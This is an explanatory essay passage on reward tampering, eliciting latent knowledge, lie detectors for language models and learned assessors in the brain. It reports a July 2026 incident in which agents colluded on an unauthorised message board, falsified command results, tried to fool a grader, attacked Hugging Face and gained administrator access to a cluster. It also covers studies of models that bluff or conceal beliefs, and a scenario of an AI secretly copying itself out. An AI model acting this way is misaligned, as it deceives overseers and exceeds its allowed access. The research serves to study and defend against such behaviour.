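Claim 8 is that an agent which foresees this problem may have an instrumental goal to preserve its world model. If a new model would make it pursue something else later, the agent does better by its current standards if it keeps the old one, much as the earlier agent avoided the user to protect its rock-collecting rule. This could be awkward for designers who want the robot to keep learning. They could reduce the conflict by updating the reward function whenever they update the model, so that the reward still refers to the box.

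Claim 9 is that an agent that plans as though its current model will always guide it has no instrumental goal to influence that model. Both claims assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the world model is *private*, meaning that it affects the outside world only through the agent's actions. A model that people could inspect and respond to wouldn't be private.

Even then, a belief-based reward prevents input tampering only if the reward function interprets the belief correctly. Otherwise the robot can seek out beliefs that the reward function misreads, much as it might seek out brown coats to satisfy the pixel rule. Finding a belief inside a trained network is also difficult, and training the learner on a measurement of its belief may change what that measurement tracks.

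The belief also has to contain the relevant fact, and it can't hold more information than the robot's past actions and observations provide. If no view of the warehouse ever reveals what is behind the tall boxes, predicting views doesn't require a model to represent what is there. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the robot only when it is clear that it has finished the task, which gives it a reason to find out. In the earlier example, a threshold of 0.9 would give a robot whose belief stood at 0.6 a reason to check, whereas the threshold of 0.5 rewarded it for looking away.

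These results are about the incentives of idealised planners. Everitt and colleagues say the next step is to turn the principles into practical algorithms and test whether they work where tampering is possible.

### Approval of a different action

In 2020 Uesato, Kumar and colleagues proposed another remedy, *decoupled approval*. It accepts that the agent may corrupt its feedback, and tries to stop the corruption from reinforcing the action that caused it. In each situation, the agent independently draws two actions from its policy. It carries out one, and a supervisor judges how good the other would be.

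Suppose the robot takes action a, which corrupts the feedback channel and adds a bonus c(a) to the approval it returns. The supervisor is assessing a different action, q, and gives it approval A(q), so training credits q with A(q) + c(a). Because the robot drew q independently of a, every possible q gets the same bonus on average, and no action gains an advantage. In ordinary training, the bonus would go to a itself and reinforce the tampering.

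The calculation fails if the corruption depends on the question. A robot that could make the channel report high approval only for tampering would still learn to tamper. Everitt and colleagues list decoupled approval among methods for learning the right reward function, many of which ask for feedback on hypothetical behaviour. That makes decoupled approval a poor match for simple built-in sensors, because a scale can't weigh a box the robot has only considered moving.

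### Whether current models pursue the grader

All of this assumes that the agent tries to get reward. But a model can earn a lot of reward in training without representing reward, for instance because it has learned to like shelving boxes. Both kinds of model do the same thing whenever the judge rewards what the designers want, so we can't tell from a model's behaviour which kind it is.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether language models follow their users or their grader, the automated process that scores their answers, by changing what the models believed about each one's preferences. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents implied that the grader preferred one style of code and that users preferred another.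 The other copy's documents implied the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style it thinks the grader prefers, the model is following the grader over the users.

The method needs a conflict between grader and user because a model that learns only that the grader likes a certain style might reasonably infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for all three.

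They then applied it to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Later copies sided more with the grader, on average across 14 coding tests. When the documents instead set users against the company's leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

One test forced the model to choose between keeping an explicit promise of honesty and completing its task.

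| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This is strong evidence that the later model's beliefs about its grader affected its behaviour, because the documents given to the two copies differed in which preference they attributed to whom. It is weaker evidence about the models people use, which go through safety training. The trend also varied between tests. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

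In the experiment, these models did what they thought the judge wanted, and none of them tampered with it. But Højmark and colleagues also describe copies of o3 that searched for and read the scripts that graded them, which an agent might well do before tampering.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents tried to tamper with a judge during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In this test, an agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data called the flag as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

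Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce correct flags without solving their tasks. They held back because they had read about the test and believed the scorer would also check how they got the flag. They therefore spent much of their effort trying to get past this second check. METR groups the attempts into three approaches: replacing the target program with one they could break into, altering the record of their actions, and interfering with the grading process. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, falsifying the record is input tampering, and changing how the grading works is function tampering.

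The agents had only partial success. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified results from the agents' commands, and all the falsifications were small-scale. By 13 July, the end of the period METR investigated, the agents hadn't found a general way to deceive the scorer.

Their attempts also show how the shared-observation restraint works in practice. When an agent falsified the result of a command, it saw the same false result that went into the transcript, so it lost the true one. The restraint is weaker when an agent can store what it knows somewhere else. Some agents tried to force a reset that would have erased recent transcript entries and their own memory of the same period, but their notes on the message board would have survived.

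METR and OpenAI emphasise different motives for the attack on Hugging Face, but their accounts overlap. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls looking up solutions online a primary driver. But OpenAI also says that reasoning about the grader kept many agents working on the attack days after they had the correct flag.

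OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag. The other check that the agents expected didn't exist, and their efforts didn't improve their scores. They were responding to a judge they had inferred from a published paper and its code, which fits Højmark and colleagues' finding that beliefs about a grader can drive behaviour. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced attempts to search for hidden files or evaluation code and to probe system settings. These attempts had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

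A judge that could read the agents' beliefs would have had a great advantage here, because the agents knew they had obtained their flags illegitimately and often wrote this in their reasoning. METR noticed that they were very interested in altering the record of their actions but didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but one explanation it offers is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning, so the agents may have learned not to worry about scorers reading it. If that is right, a judge that rewarded or penalised models for their reasoning could give them a reason to disguise it.

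## When the agent knows something the sensors do not show

The agents in the July 2026 incident often wrote down that they had obtained their flags illegitimately, so people could learn this by reading their reasoning. But a system can also use a fact without writing it down. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), at the research nonprofit Alignment Research Center, asked how to train a system to report such facts truthfully. The problem is usually called ELK, after the title of their report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

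### The diamond in the vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a building called the SmartVault, which contains a diamond, a camera and many devices for stopping thieves. The devices are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI runs them. Its world model, called the predictor, takes the camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that will follow. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and another model learns to predict their judgements. The AI then searches through many sequences of actions for one that leads to good-looking footage.

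People can follow some of these sequences, such as shutting a door, but a sequence they can't follow might replace the diamond with a convincing fake. The predicted footage would still show a diamond, so people would approve the sequence. But Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor could forecast this footage accurately only by working out what would happen in the room, so its internal state must reflect the swap somehow. In this sense the predictor "knows" that the diamond is gone.

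The owner simply wants to know whether the diamond is still in the room. In the discussion of *ARC's first technical report*, Cotra explains that the method of theft may be beyond human understanding, as long as people can understand that the diamond is gone.

### Adding more sensors

The owner could install more cameras or put a scale under the diamond, and this helps. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, point out that if an AI hacks only one of two cameras, the recordings will conflict and the owner will know something is wrong.

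Suppose a random tampering plan has an even chance of fooling each sensor, independently of the others. With ten sensors, only one plan in 1,024 fools them all. But if the AI's predictor can forecast all ten sensors and the AI searches through a million tampering plans, it will find nearly a thousand that fool every sensor. Their predicted readings are as good as those of a plan that keeps the diamond safe, so the AI has no reason to prefer the safe plan. Ten more sensors would cut the thousand to about one, but a longer search would raise the number again.

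The predictor has to model every sensor that counts towards the score, because the AI compares plans by their predicted readings. The owner could keep one sensor secret and use it only to check the results afterwards. The secret sensor would catch some thefts, but too late to save those diamonds. If the owner retrained the AI on that sensor's readings, the AI would have to model it too.

Christiano and colleagues still recommend having many independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on them, partly because people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

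### The translator and the simulator

The owner could instead try to get the answer from the predictor by adding a *reporter*, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Engineers would train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that its answers stay truthful in situations that people can't follow.

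This training could produce a *direct translator*, which converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond among those points and reports whether it is inside the vault. But training could also produce a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would conclude from watching the predicted footage. If a convincing fake has replaced the diamond on the pedestal, the simulator reports that the diamond is in the vault, while the translator reports that it is not.

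The translator reports whether the diamond is there according to the predictor's internal state. The simulator reports what a person would conclude from the footage the predictor predicts. People label the training data by watching the footage, so the simulator matches every label. If the engineers keep only cases in which people are right, the translator matches every label too, so both reporters get a perfect score and more data of the same kind won't separate them. If people unknowingly mislabel 1 per cent of the cases, the translator disagrees with those labels while the simulator still matches them all, so training favours the simulator.

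This doesn't show that training will produce the simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter would simply translate, since the predictor has already modeled the situation. But they want a method that works in the worst case, because they fear that a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another. They therefore reject a proposal once they can describe a plausible case in which it fails.

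Several proposals try to get better labels. In one, a person would operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label the result. If the operator exploits the ninth of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software and the observers check only others, the operator can still label the result correctly when the observers would get it wrong. Training on these labels penalises a reporter that imitates the observers, but not one that imitates a more thorough observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands. AI assistants might teach people the physics, but training a network may discover such things far more efficiently than any process that also explains them.

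The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a strategy that doesn't depend on better labels. It uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen, and rewards reporters whose answers differ between the two. A human simulator has to give the same answer for both worlds because it uses only the footage. However, a reporter could also earn the reward by responding to some other difference between the worlds.

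*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model with evaluators of varying quality, conditioning it on how good each evaluator is, and then asking it to answer as it would for an ideal one. If no training label comes from an ideal evaluator, the model has to extrapolate, and it might arrive at what a very careful person would believe, which could still be wrong.

### Clues from failed tampering

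In 2023, Roger and colleagues, mostly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built a set of tests for part of this problem. The tests cover *measurement tampering*, in which an AI manipulates several measurements to make a bad outcome look good. They expected tampering to be easier to detect than hidden knowledge in general, because clumsy tampering leaves the measurements inconsistent with each other.

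| Test cases | Measurements | Example of a false success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs that add and remove objects in a vault | The vault's greatest shine and hardness, and its printed contents | The diamond is gone, but a hard rock and altered code imitate it | Four methods beat simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | What an auditor learns from the bank's website, a phone call and transaction records | The AI forges the website and the records | Better than baselines, but far from perfect |
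| Texts edited according to a list of conditions | Whether the result has positive emotions, predictions and film references | Other edits happen to add all three | Somewhat better than baselines |
| Computer functions | Whether each test passes | A wrong function passes every test | No method beat the baselines |

Each dataset includes *trusted* cases, which are simple enough for people to rule out tampering. The other cases may involve tampering, but the detection method has no labels showing which ones do. Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements, then froze it and fitted a probe to its internal activations. In their most promising method, they trained the probe to distinguish trusted cases from cases whose measurements disagree, then applied it to cases in which every measurement looks good. They hoped that successful and failed tampering would leave similar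 signs in the activations.

They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random real success above a random fake one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the diamond programs, the probe for disagreement scored 0.93, a probe that learned to tell trusted successes from all other apparent successes scored 0.91, and a method that changed the language model's own training scored 0.89. The researchers also fitted two bell curves to the scores to set a cut-off, without any true labels, that was meant to let through 5 per cent of the fakes. It let through 3.8 per cent with the probe for disagreement and 3.5 per cent with the other probe.

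The methods did worst on the edited texts and the computer functions, where failed tampering leaves no strong evidence. A function with an innocent mistake may pass some tests and fail others, so disagreement between tests is weak evidence of tampering. This suggests choosing sensors that nearly always agree when nobody interferes with them. The experiments were also easier than the real problem in one respect, because Roger and colleagues used fixed data and didn't train any model to evade detection.

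The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* pursues the related idea of looking inside the predictor for the difference between a diamond that stays and one that only appears to stay. Roger and colleagues explain that the cameras normally agree because the diamond is there, but after tampering they agree for some other reason. An accurate predictor might compute its predictions in recognisably different ways in the two cases, though Roger and colleagues aren't sure that this notion is coherent.

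### Models that deny what they know

In 2025, researchers began training language models to keep secrets, so that they could check whether a method recovered the right answer. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. They recovered the word both from the model's outputs and from its internal activations. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compares techniques for recovering a fact from three families of models that use the fact but deny knowing it. In the techniques that did best in every setting, the investigator writes the beginning of the model's reply, and the model reveals the secret as it continues. These techniques don't involve reading the model's activations.

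Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model trained to say something false may not be lying. It may have come to believe the falsehood, or learned to produce the words without any belief about them. At the UK's AI Security Institute, they therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning shows they believe one thing while telling the user another. One kind believes the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denies having any information about the user's gender when asked.

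They tried several lie detectors on these models and, for comparison, on models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers classified as honest, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Median balanced accuracy: prompted lies | Trained lies | AUROC: prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive statements | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
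| Probe applied as the model answers "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A separate AI that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. This score is inflated because Cooney and colleagues had kept only the cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks lies above honest answers, whereas balanced accuracy also depends on where the researchers put the cut-off. The probe trained on honest and deceptive statements fell almost to chance in balanced accuracy because its cut-off had become nearly useless, but its AUROC was still 0.75, so it kept some of its ability to rank answers.

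### What a bluffing model still represents

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found a clearer case of the same pattern in models that had learned to bluff through reinforcement learning. In each logic puzzle, the models had to decide whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. If p1 and p2 are facts, and the rules give p3 from p1 and p2, and p4 from p3, then p4 is derivable. If the last rule requires p6 instead of p3, and p6 is neither given nor derivable, then p4 is underivable.

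A checker can verify a proof that the goal is derivable. It can also verify that the goal isn't derivable by checking a complete list of everything that is. But the researchers deliberately gave some reward for the answer "derivable" even without a valid proof. This imitates a common problem in programming, where tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right. With some reward values, the models ended up calling nearly every puzzle derivable.

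Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a probe to the original model's activations that separated derivable from underivable puzzles. They applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing. Its AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99, so it nearly always scored a derivable puzzle above an underivable one. However, the underivable puzzles' scores had risen, so at the original cut-off the probe classed 55 to 98 per cent of them as derivable, matching the models' false answers. In models that ended up honest, the same probe and cut-off were right 91 to 99.6 per cent of the time.

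This is good evidence that a model can go on representing a distinction that its answers no longer reflect. An engineer who relied on the old cut-off would have missed this and concluded that the model believed its own bluffs. Setting a new cut-off requires puzzles with known answers, or perhaps a method like the two bell curves, which needs a batch containing both kinds of puzzle. The result comes from one 3-billion-parameter model on one kind of puzzle. The training also didn't reward the model for its probe score, and doing so might have changed the outcome.

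### "Do not lie" and "do not get caught"

Byrnes has a different reason for wanting the judge to look inside the learner. In *Reward Function Design*, he calls a reward function *behaviourist* if it depends only on visible behaviour and the state of the world. Such a reward can punish only the lies that the judge detects, even if its designers intended it to punish all lying. Because it effectively penalises getting caught, Byrnes expects the AI to learn not to get caught.

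Suppose an undetected lie gains the learner g, a detected lie brings a penalty of c, and the judge detects a fraction d of all lies. A learner that lies indiscriminately gains (1 − d)g − dc per lie on average, which is negative if the penalty is large enough. But a learner that can predict which lies the judge will miss can tell only those, and it gains g each time, however large the penalty is. In the vault example, the translator and the simulator earn the same reward on carefully chosen data, whereas here the selective liar earns more than the honest learner.

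Byrnes imagines a laboratory AI that sometimes breaks the rules without getting caught, at first in minor and deniable ways. Because this keeps leading to reward, the AI learns that breaking rules unnoticed is generally good. Eventually it secretly copies itself onto the internet to gather resources and power.

Byrnes compares this AI with himself. If a supernatural being offered him a button that would destroy a planet of happy aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea, and nobody would ever find out, he wouldn't press it. He attributes this to the fact that human brains, unlike most AI reward functions, respond to thoughts as well as events. People feel a little pride from imagining how their friends would react, so even a secret act can have a consequence for the person who does it. Byrnes thinks that innate social drives depend on access to some of the thoughts in the rest of the brain,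 and that AI reward functions may need similar access to an AI's thoughts.

His argument assumes that undetected lies earn more reward than honesty. Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments show that this depends on how much each is rewarded. On an underivable puzzle, a bluff always earned b, because the reward never penalised it. An honest attempt earned r if the checker accepted the model's evidence, which happened with probability p, so it earned pr on average. They predicted that honesty would survive if pr/b was greater than 1. If the checker accepts a model's evidence 77 per cent of the time, an accepted attempt must earn at least 1.3 times as much as a bluff.

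The researchers tested this in seven conditions, using logic puzzles, computer programs and school mathematics. No run above the threshold ended with the model collapsing into the answer that guaranteed a reward. Some runs slightly below it also recovered, because the checker rewarded only valid evidence and the model got better at producing it. As a control, the researchers rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine with random rewards collapsed, while five with the checker ended training at least 60 per cent honest, some after falling far lower.

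The full condition for a training step to make the model more honest is p̃r/b > 1 + κ. Here p̃ is the success rate, weighted towards puzzles on which the model still gives both answers, and κ is the pull towards bluffing from puzzles where the unchecked answer is correct. This pull fades as the model settles on one answer to those puzzles, so runs just above the threshold moved towards bluffing at first and then recovered. Rewarding honesty too much also causes errors. When pr/b was 3, two programming models labelled about half of all correct programs buggy.

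These results weaken the claim that a judge that misses lies must teach lying, but Byrnes still has a strong case. Bottman and Oblomkov could set the rewards because they had a checker for honest answers and knew how often the model could satisfy it, and designers often have neither. The models' honesty also varied with the rewards, as one would expect if they had learned what gets rewarded. OpenAI's finding that training had reinforced attempts to look for hidden evaluation code fits the early part of Byrnes's laboratory story. The later part, in which small violations lead to an escape, is still a forecast.

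A learner also has to try undetected lying before the reward can reinforce it, and it may choose not to. Byrnes gives the example of the many people who refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although their brains would reward them for taking it. An AI that came to value honesty early might likewise avoid lies because being rewarded for them would change its values, and designers could help by halting changes to its desires at that point. Byrnes replies that stopping all such changes after a fixed time is too crude. He thinks more selective versions could help, but the result would depend on what the AI happened to learn first. It is also harder for programmers to predict what an AI will end up trying to do if it protects its desires from its own reward function.

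High penalties may work better when training also keeps the model close to its starting point. *The Deception Problem*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that models trained with a lie detector stayed honest when both conditions held. Byrnes is mainly concerned with future brain-like AI, and he applies his argument to language models only if their abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning rather than from their initial training on text.

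Another suggestion is to have an AI infer what people want from their behaviour. Byrnes answers that someone would first have to work out which parts of a learned world model, if any, correspond to a person or to human values. His own proposal faces the same difficulty, because a reward function can't respond to a thought until someone has located it in the model.

### Confirming a reading

For a judge to use the learner's beliefs, engineers need to be able to find those beliefs, read them, and confirm that the reading is right. In the warehouse, they can check a reading of "box on shelf" against the scale while the scale works, but not when it is wrong or missing, which is when the reading is most useful.

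Cooney and colleagues describe a similar circularity in testing lie detectors. Researchers need a model they know is lying for the test, and they can know this only by detecting the lie in some other way. The tests therefore cover only lies that people can already detect by other means.

They partly solved this by looking for the same belief in several places. After finding it in the written reasoning, they gave the models unfamiliar tasks in which the user's gender mattered but nobody asked about it. One version acted on its hidden belief in 60 per cent of cases, and a version built on a newer model did so in 78 per cent. Engineers could check the warehouse robot in a similar way. If a reading indicates that the robot believes a box has fallen behind the shelf, its plans should also treat the box as being there.

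This kind of evidence may be enough for an auditor who combines it with other clues. But Cooney and colleagues think that current lie detectors fall far short of supporting a high-confidence claim about what a model believes, such as a 95 per cent probability that it does not believe it has a particular goal. Even on lies that GLM 5.1 was prompted to tell, their best detector that didn't read the model's written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91. A reward based on a learner's beliefs would probably also need a very reliable reading of them, because the learner can gain from any errors it finds.

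EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, a review of a contest for lie detectors, points out that most lies in such tests concern facts that someone can check. It is less clear how a judge weaker than the model could check a lie about how to weigh evidence, a kind of judgement common in research. Someone can eventually look on the shelf for the box, but there may be no comparable way to check whether a model sincerely thinks that a set of experiments supports a conclusion.

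## Combining built-in sensors with learned readers of the world model

To find "box on shelf" in a robot's world model, engineers need examples with known answers, and a scale under the shelf can provide them automatically. Byrnes thinks the brain handles its own version of the problem in this way. Innate sensors provide the answers, and small predictors use them to learn to read the rest of the brain. In the warehouse, the process would have four steps:

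1. The robot puts a box on the shelf, and the scale gives a heavy reading.
2. Training adjusts the learned assessor so that it would have predicted that reading from the state of the world model a moment earlier.
3. After many boxes, the assessor's output rises whenever the world model contains whatever usually precedes a heavy reading. This can happen at a shelf without a scale, or when the robot is only considering a plan.
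4. The reward function combines the assessor's output with the scale's own reading, using a fixed rule.

Training reduces the squared error (s − A(z))², where A(z) is the assessor's prediction from the world model's state z, and s is the scale's reading a moment later.

This avoids the obstacle that led Byrnes to the idea of separate sensors. Genes can't specify which neurons will represent salt or spiders, but they can specify where an assessor's output goes and which sensor trains it. The assessor then learns which neurons are relevant. Byrnes suggests that the brain has perhaps hundreds of assessors, each predicting a different signal, such as goosebumps, a stress hormone or a salty taste. He says he can bring on tears by imagining kittens shivering in the rain, because an assessor for crying has learned to respond to that thought.

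Another assessor predicts *valence*, the brain's overall signal that a thought or plan is good or bad, and works much like a value function. Innate circuits combine all these predictions with their own sensory input to set the actual valence. If it is high, the plan stays in mind and controls behaviour; otherwise, another thought replaces it. So a person who once enjoyed prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake, can later plan to order it, even though no innate circuit refers to that cake.

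### When the sensors have nothing to report

Byrnes gives the example of feeling cold and going upstairs for a sweater. He gets warm only at the end, so something has to keep him walking for the thirty seconds before that. He proposes that when an innate circuit has no strong evidence of its own, it passes on the assessor's prediction as though it were the true signal. Once the sweater is on, the circuit uses its own sensory input instead, and any difference between that signal and the prediction trains the assessor.

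The assessor's training target is therefore s when the sensors have evidence and A(z) when they don't. In the second case the error is A(z) − A(z) = 0, so the assessor learns nothing while the situation stays the same. If new information changes the prediction on the way upstairs, the later prediction becomes the target for the earlier one.

This raises a worry about self-deception. If predicting warmth feels good, a person might do better to stay downstairs and keep predicting it. Byrnes answers that the world model learns by predicting sensory input, which limits what a person can believe. Byrnes can imagine a cat on his desk, but he can't make himself believe he is looking at one. He adds that the innate circuits eventually override predictions that don't come true. In his simplest example, an assessor triggers the production of digestive enzymes before a meal. If no food arrives for a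 long time, an innate circuit stops production anyway, and the assessor learns from the correction.

Training adjusts the assessor to match the sensor, not to raise the reward, so it avoids the wishful thinking that a reward computed from belief alone allows. But the learner can still find thoughts that the assessor misreads, and training corrects the assessor only afterwards, if the sensor detects the mistake at all.

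### The hidden spider

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes compares a big spider in view with one that a person has good reason to think is nearby but can't see. Genes can build a detector for the visible spider but not for the hidden one, because the hidden one may produce no distinctive sight, sound or smell. The only clue is that the two situations involve many of the same concepts.

Suppose a person gets a reward of −1 for seeing a spider, which then crawls behind a cushion. The reward returns to 0 if it depends only on the detector. At first the person's value function may still treat the situation as bad, say −0.8, because it resembles the earlier one. But each uneventful encounter with a hidden spider trains the value towards 0. If each encounter removes a tenth of the remaining gap, the value is about −0.1 after twenty encounters. The person has learned that hidden spiders are fine,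 and could learn to respond to a visible one by closing their eyes.

A learned assessor can sit between the world model and the reward function. It learns to predict the detector's signal from concepts such as "spider" and "close to me", which stay active when the spider is out of sight.

| Situation | Innate detector | Reward from the detector alone | Reward with an assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider in view | Active | −1 | −1 |
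| Same spider, eyes closed | Silent | 0 | −0.8 |
| Spider known to be behind the cushion | Silent | 0 | −0.8 |
| No spider | Silent | 0 | 0 |

The value function now receives a real penalty for the hidden spider, so it goes on treating the situation as bad.

However, the assessor is learning too, and it would learn to tell hidden spiders from visible ones if training treated every moment without a detector signal as proof that there was no spider. Suppose that a hidden spider comes back into view within the assessor's prediction period 5 per cent of the time. The assessor's output for hidden spiders would settle at about 0.05, and the penalty would nearly disappear. The design works only if the lack of a signal leaves the prediction in place, so the innate circuit has to distinguish the absence of a spider from a lack of information about whether one is there.

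The drawback of leaving predictions in place is that a false alarm can last indefinitely. Byrnes discusses the therapist David Burns's story of losing his fear of heights as a schoolboy. A teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about a quarter of an hour, then suddenly calm, and the fear didn't return. Byrnes suggests that an innate circuit cancelled the alarm because nothing was happening, and that this cancellation retrained the assessors. He calls this "speculation piled on top of speculation", though he thinks it is right. Such a time limit would also cancel some justified fears, such as fear of a spider that stays behind the cushion all evening.

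A person could also learn about hidden spiders by being bitten, since pain is a built-in signal. The assessor is most useful when learning this way would be too harmful or come too late.

### Salt-deprived rats

The best-known experiment on this question used a taste that is normally disgusting. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) delivered liquids through tubes into the mouths of 12 rats. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound before each squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before each squirt of sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

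The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of a severe sodium shortage. As far as the researchers knew, the rats had never been in this state before. The next day the rats saw the levers again, without any liquid. When the salt lever first appeared, they went to it, sniffed it and nibbled it within seconds. They pressed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever didn't change, and they went on ignoring the third lever. Several days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, they were much less attracted to the salt lever.

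The rats had only unpleasant memories of the lever, so a learned record of how good or bad it had been would have kept them away. Their brains must have combined the prediction that the lever meant salt with a signal that the body needed it. A simple rule for doing this would be to set the reward to p × v, where p is the learned probability of salt and v is genetically programmed to be +1 when the body lacks sodium and −1 when it doesn't. If p is 0.9, the lever is worth −0.9 normally and +0.9 after the injections. A warehouse robot could use a similar rule to value its charging station only when its battery is low, even if the battery had never run flat before.

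Robinson and Berridge also measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons, in 21 other rats. In part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, Fos rose 1,700 per cent above normal levels in rats that saw the lever while short of sodium. Dayan and Berridge (2014) point out in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that sodium shortage without the lever produced at most a third of the increase in the nucleus accumbens. The groups were small, because the 21 rats were divided among four conditions, but the pattern fits the behaviour.

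### Competing explanations

Byrnes explains the result with learned assessors in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). An assessor predicts salt whether or not the rat needs it, but innate circuits respond differently to that prediction when the body is short of sodium.

Dayan and Berridge agree that the rats had learned what the lever predicted, not only how bad it was. But their account doesn't need a separate assessor. They discuss the possibility, which goes back to Pavlov, that the lever reactivates some of the brain's sensory representation of salt. That representation could then get its value from the state of the body, much as a real taste does. The experiment can't distinguish this from Byrnes's account, because both predict the same behaviour.

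In an older model that works directly on the learned value, *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) proposed that the body's current state rescales a cue's motivating power. In the version that Robinson and Berridge apply to the salt lever, the state adds log κ to the learned value, where κ is 1 in the state in which the animal was trained. If the learned value is −1 and log κ rises from 0 to 3, the result is +2. This gives the right sign, but the sugar lever didn't become more attractive, so κ has to apply only to salt, and the brain still has to identify which lever means salt.

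*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* gives an ordinary reinforcement learner a drive that tracks how far the body is from its ideal state. This offers a natural explanation for why salt becomes rewarding, but this model too needs a learned connection between the lever and salt to explain the rats' first approach to the lever.

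Byrnes offers a less interesting explanation, that the rats' ordinary value predictions could have generalised from earlier experiences. The rats may have been slightly short of salt from time to time, and some of their food was probably slightly salty. He doesn't think this happened, but he considers it worth testing. In an earlier post that he has since replaced, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, he also considered whether the rats' brains could run imagined situations through the real reward system. He doubted it, because that system depends on hormones and thousands of pain receptors, which are hard to run on a hypothetical case.

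Any explanation also has to account for a result that seems to show the opposite. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes similar results after other changes in need. For example, rats trained to press a lever while hungry didn't immediately press it less when they were full.

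Byrnes thinks a delay of a few seconds may explain the difference. The salt arrived as the lever withdrew, whereas the sugar-water rats had to press the lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. He proposes that predictions about the body fade quickly with delay and distraction, while predictions of overall value extend much further ahead. Balleine's early work is some good evidence for this. Rats that had learned to press a food lever while hungry pressed it just as eagerly when full, but then rarely opened the flap to get the food, so only the last step before eating had adjusted to their being full.

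Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday. He ate watermelon, drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he went looking for more watermelon, and felt nauseous only when he got close to the stalls. In January 2026 Byrnes added that his own account had been oversimplified, because once Dickinson had gagged on the fruit, even thinking about it from far away would probably have made him nauseous. So in people, the thought of a food can trigger some predictions about the body even when the food isn't nearby.

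If Byrnes is right about the delay, the brain's assessors directly influence only the last few seconds of many plans. The rest of each plan depends on learned values, which can keep favouring something the body no longer needs. Engineers wouldn't have to copy this limit.

### Other ways to pair fixed and learned parts

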